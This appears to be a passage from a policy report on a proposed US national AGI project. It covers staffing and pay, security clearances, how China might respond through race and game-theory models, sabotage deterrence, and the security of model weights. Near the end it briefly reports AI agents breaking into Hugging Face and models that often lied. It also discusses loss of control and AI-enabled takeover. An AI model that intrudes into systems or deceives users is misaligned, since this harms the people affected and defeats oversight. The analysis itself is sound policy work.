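OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker, which Fore (2026) calls the highest of any technology start-up in history. According to TechSpot, the average covers a staff of about 4,000, so it includes people who are not researchers. Senior researchers can get far more. The business site CTech reports that Meta offered some people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and in a few cases up to $1 billion.

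Hiring 500 senior researchers at the top federal rate for scientists would cost the project $114 million a year in salaries. Matching OpenAI's average pay would cost $900 million a year, assuming a salary of $300,000 per researcher plus $1.5 million in place of shares. The gap is $786 million a year. At $5 million per researcher, which may be closer to the market rate for senior people, it would be about $2.4 billion.

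Even the larger gap is only 1% of an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year. The difficulty is mostly legal and political. A researcher on $1.8 million would earn four and a half times the president's salary, and members of Congress would have to defend that to voters. Companies also pay largely in shares, which cost them little cash and may rise in value, while the government would have to pay cash. The government could promise a large bonus when the project reaches AGI, but that would give the people who build and test the model a reason to declare success early.

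Existing exceptions to the federal pay caps help only a little. An agency can get permission to pay up to $253,100 for a critical post, or more if the president agrees in writing. Direct-hire authority, which NIST has used for CAISI, speeds up recruitment but doesn't raise pay. A Senate bill would extend until 2035 NIST's separate power to hire critical technical experts, according to the unofficial site Congress.wiki (2026). The exception for national laboratories is more useful, because agency heads can waive the limit on reimbursed pay for scientists and engineers whose skills the agency needs.

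Some good researchers accept lower pay to work in government. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and built a technical staff of more than a hundred. It offers them work that no company does and unusual access to unreleased models. This suggests a testing agency can attract such people, but a project to build AGI may find this harder because it would offer much the same work as the developers.

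### Clearances and citizenship

Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, and a security clearance takes two to six months or more, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Someone who goes through them in sequence could wait five to nine months. Agencies can move faster when their leaders insist, and have cleared political appointees within days. They can also issue interim clearances, which let people start work before their investigations are finished. LawAI suggests that agencies may exaggerate the risk of interim clearances. The risk would be larger in an AGI project, since one person who copied the model weights could do lasting harm before the investigation ended. New staff could work on older models until they are fully cleared.

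Citizenship requirements are harder to avoid. The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and its limited exceptions for foreigners do not cover top-secret material. Yet many leading researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures show only roughly how many people a citizenship rule would exclude from a national project, because some of the researchers have since become citizens and the figures include universities as well as companies.

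A permanent resident usually has to wait five years for citizenship, longer than most proposals expect the project to last. A 1949 law lets the government admit up to 100 people a year, including family members, as permanent residents for national security reasons, but they normally have to wait for citizenship too. Congress could create a faster route. Without one, managers would have to keep foreign researchers on unclassified work, and the people who understood a problem best might not be allowed to discuss it with those training the model. The export controls of June 2026 imposed a similar division on Anthropic's staff.

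### Shares, publishing and conscience

Federal employees may not take official actions that benefit them financially. Almost every important decision in an AGI project could affect the value of a researcher's OpenAI shares. She could sell them, but shares in a private company are often hard to sell, and she would usually lose any unvested shares by leaving. LawAI notes that ethics officials may have to judge such conflicts case by case, and that their conclusions can change as a project changes. Employment contracts can also delay hiring. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months.

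Secrecy also keeps researchers from publishing the papers on which their reputations depend. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review, even after they leave. Researchers who join a secret project give up less than they would have a few years ago, because companies have become more secretive too. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, and Nolan reports that more people left the lab around the same time. This is only weak evidence that the embargo drove them away, since rivals were also offering more money and shares that might soon be worth a great deal.

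Some researchers would refuse to join a national project for moral reasons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Other researchers might join because they expected a national project to be more careful than a company. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. If one project employed all frontier AI researchers, someone with the same complaint would have no comparable laboratory to move to.

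### How the Manhattan Project recruited

Oppenheimer recruited for Los Alamos by visiting universities and wartime laboratories, although he could tell people little about the work until they agreed to come. He usually paid academics about what they already earned. That was enough because the country was at war, many scientists feared a German bomb, and no company was offering far more for the same skills. The Army had planned to make the scientists officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian. The Army also filled technical jobs with soldiers who had scientific training, about 1,800 of them at Los Alamos by 1945.

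Refugees and other émigrés did some of the most important work. Hans Bethe, who had left Germany after the Nazis dismissed him, led the theoretical division. Enrico Fermi, an Italian, directed the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year and a half before he became an American citizen. Today's usual citizenship requirement would have excluded Fermi and the spy Klaus Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, spies who were born in New York.

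Groves did not let security vetting delay people he needed. Oppenheimer had already been running the laboratory for months when, in July 1943, Groves ordered his security officers to clear him despite their doubts about his communist associates.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, but almost everyone else stayed. A project that recruits people by telling them that China is racing towards AGI could face more resignations than Los Alamos did if the evidence for this turned out to be poor, because its staff would have many other job options.

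### What Washington has tried

A federal hiring drive called the AI Talent Surge brought in about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, LawAI reports. The following year, the Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

In December 2025 the administration launched the US Tech Force, which places early-career engineers in federal agencies for up to two years. Johnivan (2025), in *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'*, reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), had hoped for 1,000 recruits as early as March 2026. Ten had started work by May, about 60 by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*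 (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained that onboarding recruits took too long. Another official blamed the legal preference for veterans, and his agency temporarily put him on leave after he said so in public.

Tech Force hiring sped up, and the programme has added a branch for the Pentagon, which Graham (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. But Tech Force mainly looks for junior people to modernise government computer systems. Such recruits are much easier to find than senior AI researchers, and the government still needed eleven months to place 500 of them.

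CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026). The reason was reportedly Burns's work at Anthropic. Fall resigned three months later, as MeriTalk confirmed, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in. At the end of September, two of CAISI's teams were not hiring (NIST 2026). If officials rule out people because the government has quarrelled with their former employer, a national project will lose candidates who are very hard to replace.

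### Borrowing staff and taking over teams

Companies can lend staff to the government, an arrangement called secondment. Tech Force expects to draw its experienced managers from partner companies, on unpaid leave or after they resign. A seconded manager brings current knowledge, but someone who plans to return to Google in a year has a reason not to fail Google's model in a safety test. The project could assign seconded staff to build models and leave acceptance tests to permanent employees.

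The government can avoid the federal pay caps by hiring researchers through a contractor, as it does at the national laboratories, but it then needs enough experts of its own to judge the contractor's advice. Twenty well-paid civil servants who can run tests themselves may be more useful to the government than another hundred researchers on the contractor's payroll.

Taking over whole teams avoids recruiting and training people one by one. It also brings in the company's managers and their views about which risks are acceptable, and officials would find it hard to overrule a team they could not replace. A takeover also cannot make people stay. Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Former staff told Nolan that they had joined a research laboratory and then had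 to build products for Google. A change from commercial work to secret government work would be at least as large, and some people would leave to found new companies. Congress could require the project to report its ratio of hires to departures every quarter, with senior staff listed separately, so that an exodus would show before the work slowed down.

### How far AI reduces the numbers

AI already does a good deal of AI research. In July 2026 The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher judged GPT-5.6 better at it than most human interns. The value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Growth that fast can't last long, since it would multiply the value about 4,000-fold in a year. The figure also measures use, which is only weak evidence of how many colleagues the AI could replace.

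However, Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. Most of that growth came before the newest models, so it is weak evidence about 2027. Companies may also hire more people because each employee can now direct more agents.

AI seems likely to replace junior work first. This would ease the government's recruiting problem less than it might appear, because the government can already recruit junior engineers. The project would still need senior researchers to choose experiments and notice when a promising result is wrong, and companies might pay even more for them.

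If AI eventually takes over most of that work as well, a few hundred people might be enough. At $5 million each, 200 researchers would cost $1 billion a year, and the government could grant them security clearances much faster than it could for 2,000. But fewer people could then notice an improper order or refuse to carry it out. The project would also need the best research models from its first day, and those belong to the companies whose staff it would be trying to hire.

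## Predicting how rival states would respond

Advocates of a national AGI project usually justify it by what China might do, but they have said less about how China would respond to it. If China responded by speeding up its own AI development, the United States could spend $244 billion a year and end up with a smaller lead in a more dangerous race.

### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

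*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

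A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because it has 0.01 less safety in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut, and they keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

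With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so a team loses 0.002 from the same cut and gains as much as before. The teams stop cutting only when safety falls to 0.2, where the risk of disaster is 80%.

Information raises the chance of disaster because teams can see how close the race is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but a close rival forces it to drop precautions. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead must keep its safety level at or below 0.1, or the runner-up could overtake it by taking larger risks. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

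| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

These percentages show which way the risk moves and are not estimates for the real world. A national project that pooled American developers would reduce the number of teams, but calling it a Manhattan Project could increase enmity with China. Going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 leaves the risk at 67% if capabilities are known, and lowers it from 60% to 50% if they are not. Whether a national project would raise the risk in this model therefore depends on how much enmity it adds.

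Sharing the prize would reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, effective enmity would halve. With two teams and known capabilities, that would cut the risk from 67% to 42%. A government could similarly promise to share AGI's benefits, though the winner might by then be powerful enough to break its promise.

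The model's result on information is less certain, because its teams choose their precautions only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other has slowed down. Secrecy might therefore reduce the danger when rivals are determined to race, but increase it when they would like to stop.

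People have also played a simplified version of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop AI unsafely. Players in a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a large American lead would make China more careful.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They start from two assumptions they find in the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without defending either assumption, they identify three dangers that would follow if both were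 true.

The most immediate risk is war. If American superintelligence could disarm China's nuclear forces, China's leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished. They might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and gamble that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. China might not attack if it did not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand superintelligence. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work because the project needs enormous data centres. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then it would be so close behind that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. If China could steal the model weights, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

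Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if nobody could control it. It would also have to advance extremely fast to get that far ahead of rivals who were improving too, leaving researchers little time to adapt their safety methods.

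A national AGI project could also concentrate power. Whoever controlled the AGI could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces, and so end the democracy that the project was meant to protect from China.

The argument is persuasive against anyone who accepts both assumptions. A sponsor could reject the first by arguing that AGI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and Katzke and Futerman agree that such AGI might not give anyone a decisive advantage. But the sponsor would also lose the most urgent reason to race.

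### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each country likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to. The next table uses their numbers, with the US payoff first. (Their own table fits their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
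|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A prisoner's dilemma needs only one change, which is to make racing alone worth 12 instead of 2.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 10.

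In the trust dilemma, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even with imperfect inspections. But the required confidence rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9, both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, but the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back.

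The main objection is that leaders may prefer to win alone. A payoff of 2 for racing alone makes sense if the racer is likely to suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its political system. A president who trusts the engineers and doubts that China would attack might put the payoff far above 10. The danger to the political system may not deter leaders at all, because the person who holds concentrated power could benefit from it even though it harms citizens.

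Other models support both views. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, and the paper connects this to governments that see coming second as an infinite loss. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that incentives favour speed until governments create ways to coordinate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is mostly about what leaders believe, and mathematics can't resolve that.

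Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a government that fears superintelligence and builds it anyway. In the example, American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of their own system. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control, so they build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse their decision.

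### Sabotage

A rival that could not keep up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. A rival could secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from seeking dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in it.

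To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside, and tell each other how they would escalate. A project as secret as Los Alamos would prevent rivals from seeing inside. Putting most of the country's chips at one or two sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit.

One precedent is the Allied attacks on German nuclear research in the Second World War. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which produced heavy water for the research. The Germans repaired the plant within months, and American bombers attacked it that November. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so they did not risk starting one. A closer comparison is the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided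 against it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over computing that looked harmless. Officials might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM works only if data centres are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A national project would probably try to keep everyone out. If it succeeded, rivals could no longer count on being able to sabotage it later, so they might attack earlier.

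### Comparing a national project with other strategies

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction. They compare a US national project with an international system that could halt dangerous AI development (which they call an "Off Switch"), the current light-touch approach, and a world in which states deter one another through sabotage.

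| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements of how each strategy would work once in place, so the halt gets low ratings even though they list "difficult to implement" as a drawback. Their version of a national project also races for superintelligence and control over AI worldwide. A more modest project could deserve better ratings, especially for war.

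The national project carries less risk of misuse than the light-touch approach, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but more risk of war and of a lasting bad regime. Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail. The American lead could be too small, dangerous capabilities could spread, or a war could break out. Chips or methods could prove inadequate, and the AI could be misaligned. Superintelligence might not give a decisive advantage, and the government might abuse it or be unable to use it. If the project had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each failure, it would have a 21% chance of avoiding all seven. But some of the failures would probably occur together, which would improve those odds.

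They also think the government could stop one project more easily than several companies if it decided that AI development had become too dangerous, a benefit that critics of centralisation can overlook.

Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race, the United States could lose, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman also list war and loss of control, but their third risk is power concentration rather than losing. The possibility of losing deserves more attention than advocates usually give it. A state that starts a race because it is ahead may find that its rival is better at pooling its companies' resources and building power stations.

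Rendall and colleagues think American safety research could help even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. The United States could share alignment methods with China for the same reason.

### Whether China would speed up

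One way to predict China's response to an American AGI project is to ask how Americans would respond to a Chinese one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president after learning of a fictional Chinese plan to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants often wanted more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving American laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a stronger response, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

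If Chinese officials reasoned in the same way, they would react most strongly to an American project that its sponsors described as a race for permanent superiority. They would certainly read the bill, but they may reason differently.

According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the more common argument for racing is that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, American restraint would give up the lead for nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues, however, that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race.

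A better reply for advocates is that Katzke and Futerman compare racing with mutual restraint, but American companies would keep building AGI with private money if Congress rejected a national project. The companies' work already gives China a reason to hurry. A state project would add to that reason mainly by involving the military, pooling chips and announcing a goal of dominance, so a civilian project with published aims might add little.

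Some scholars go further and think that speed could make the world safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead and governments might miscalculate. She argues that faster development would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is already causing developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on AGI making the balance of power clearer when it arrives, but governments could still disagree about what a new model can do, as they do now.

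### Using a lead to slow down later

The most promising safety argument for a national project is that a larger lead gives the leader more time. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Pooling chips could speed up American AGI development. The United States could then pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be most valuable, without letting China overtake it. The race model supports this argument, since at an enmity of 1 a leader that is 0.6 ahead can adopt a safety level of 0.6.

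Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and pooling resources brings its AGI forward by six months. If China does nothing, the lead grows to 18 months. If China responds by bringing its own AGI forward by nine months, the lead is nine months, shorter than at the start. If China then steals the US model's weights, the United States loses its lead.

Hadshar and Davidson raise most of these doubts themselves. Bureaucracy and reduced innovation could make a central project slower than they assume. China might blockade Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. A central project would be harder to steal from, but China would put more effort into trying. Politicians who had created the project to beat China could also find it difficult to order a pause, however large the lead. Their best guess is that racing between the US and China would intensify, but they are very uncertain. They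 could be wrong, for instance, if China lacked the chips to respond.

Those who argue for gaining a lead also need to say what the country would do after winning, because a project without a plan is unlikely to use its lead for safety. *Winning arms races* raises the question of whether the leader would disarm its rivals, share the technology or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth until they caught up.

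### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice overestimated a rival's weapons programme, and each mistake shaped its own programme. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, because Germany had excellent physicists and had seized uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists had not even built a working reactor. The Manhattan Project continued, and its leaders had no plan for what to do if the original reason for it disappeared.

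The mistaken belief in a missile gap was less excusable. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had studied satellite photographs and cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. They had based the earlier estimates mostly on what Soviet factories could produce, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had given some of the highest.

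Both cases suggest that officials who claim China is racing to AGI should say whether they mean that China wants AGI, could build it or has started a project, since evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. They should also list what they would expect to see if they were right. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking data centres and chips, and checking whether leading researchers have disappeared from public life or stopped publishing. Checking publications worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing research on fission and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Electricity use is a less reliable sign, because a government could hide chips in a steelworks that already uses a lot of power.

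Who benefits from the claim also matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China. The group included Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the warning about sabotage. People with an interest in a claim can still be right, and Schmidt may have been right both times, but Congress should ask for the underlying evidence.

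### Whether China has a state AGI project

As of December 2026, there is no good public evidence that China has a state project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They pointed out that China was not obviously talking or acting as if it were in a race, at least in public, and that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race were missing. They also cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues are critics of racing, but the testimony and the commission staff paper from earlier in 2026 also described a Chinese effort to put AI to use.

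A hidden project remains possible, and Chinese policy could change quickly. Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of many of their models, so a sudden stop would be one of the clearest signs of a change, along with an order to pool the companies' chips or the disappearance of well-known researchers. Congress could require the intelligence agencies to report on these signs, including any dissenting views, before it funds a project and every year afterwards. If the signs appeared only after the American project began, the project would be a likely cause.

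## Choosing between one project and several

Advocates also argue that a single project would make American AI development safer. Hadshar and Davidson examined this claim as well in their Forethought analysis of December 2024, updated the following March. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. A government could centralise development by merging the frontier developers or by closing all but the leader. Development is still decentralised in this sense if several companies train models, even if a strict regulator has to approve each large training run.

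### The safety case for a merger

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines alignment tests giving ambiguous results just as AI begins to speed up AI research. Delaying the next training run by three months would give engineers time to investigate. But a company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, and he doubts that they would all wait together. A single project would have no domestic rival and wouldn't depend on next quarter's sales, so its managers could delay the run.

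Aschenbrenner also wants one chain of command. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that the special boards some AI companies set up have already failed their first test. He probably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The government, by contrast, has courts, laws and generals who can refuse illegal orders.

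He accepts that regulation might be enough if AI develops slowly. If the situation changes every week, he expects officials to face decisions like those in a war, and safety standards that take years to write would come too late. He is confident that a government project would be better than leaving superintelligence to start-ups, but not that it would be competent.

A reader who commented on the Forethought analysis argued that having more AGI projects would mean more chances of producing a misaligned system, even if the projects weren't racing. One such system might be catastrophic even if all the others are safe. If each project has a 5% chance of producing one, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, because companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. A single project would also take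 the risk more than once, because it would train one model after another.

One of the two authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. They would rather have five projects of which two succeed than one project with a two-in-five chance of success. A company that solved alignment could share its method, or at least prove to others that the problem was real. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. The author thought that one good project could outweigh several bad ones for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons that could end civilisation. On that view, a merger would be more useful later than now.

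### What it takes to protect the weights

Security is the best-supported part of Aschenbrenner's case. He argues that if Chinese intelligence made stealing the model weights its top priority, no private company could prevent the theft. Good enough protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of these measures.

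Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a scale for this protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report. Each of its five security levels (SL) describes the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Attackers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student tries leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | A hacker tries a known software flaw on hundreds of companies |
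| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A gang bribes an employee |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A foreign agency has the developer on a long list of targets |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A foreign agency works for years on these weights above all else |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

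Developers are well short of that. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate, based on her dealings with the companies, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The company appears to be close to SL3 but does not fully meet it, because SL3 also requires protection against insiders. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes.

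Anthropic's controls include requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. The speed limits work because weights are large files. A thief copying two terabytes at one megabyte a second would need 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But a national project would also have suppliers, and these can be a weak point. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks, though they didn't get the weights.

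Anthropic expects models to become harder to protect from theft. Developers keep adding data centres run by different providers, attackers have better AI to help them, and stealing a model becomes more attractive as companies block easier ways of copying its abilities.

### Whether security requires a merger

Under the draft SL5 standard, a developer's network would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in an even more isolated part of the network, inside a single building, and large amounts of data could leave only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but they leave open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

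Aschenbrenner is probably right that the highest level of security requires the state. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the company's updated safety policy, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

However, the government could help secure several companies without merging them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level (SL5). One Forethought author guessed that the government could bring two to five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5. Critics answer that a thief needs to breach only the least secure company, so differences in security between companies are themselves a danger.

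One reader illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model weights from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, which might cut the chance to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 70%. The three would be as safe as the single project only if each had about a 21% chance of losing its weights. The comparison assumes that the attempts are independent and that a model stolen from the weakest company is as useful as one from the best.

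China would also try harder to steal from a single national project. If that raised the chance of theft from 50% to 70%, the advantage would disappear. The single project might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. Three laboratories with 100 staff each would have 300 people who could leak secrets, while one project with a large new budget might have 1,000.

The methods that make models better are worth stealing, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these methods, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. After a merger, one spy in the right job could learn the best methods of every developer, as Fuchs learned the bomb's design at Los Alamos. Managers could prevent this by giving each employee access to only part of the information, but Thiergart thinks that the strict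 limits typical of secret programmes would slow AI research too much.

SL5 could also limit how a national project trains and shares its models. An Apollo-sized project would probably have to spread its largest training run over several sites, which might be infeasible, according to the draft standard, if bulk data can move only on physical media. Thiergart asks whether a developer at SL5 could let anyone outside use its models. A ban on outside use would be very hard to accept for a company that depends on sales and easier for a state project, but if a state project did accept it, the public would have no access to the best AI.

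### Racing between American companies

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could achieve much of the same effect. For example, companies could need a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a significantly more capable model.

They also argue that competition can reward safety. Companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They may also make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. But a reader pointed out that in 2025 many customers, the reader included, had switched to more capable models that often lied. One author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumers, and had become more worried about racing for other reasons. The author still thought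 two projects were probably better than one, though probably also better than six.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a company can halt its own work despite commercial pressure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some of its research runs, and it says that securing its research systems has caused "great cost and delays". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, and stopping because of an ambiguous test result, as in Aschenbrenner's example, would be harder.

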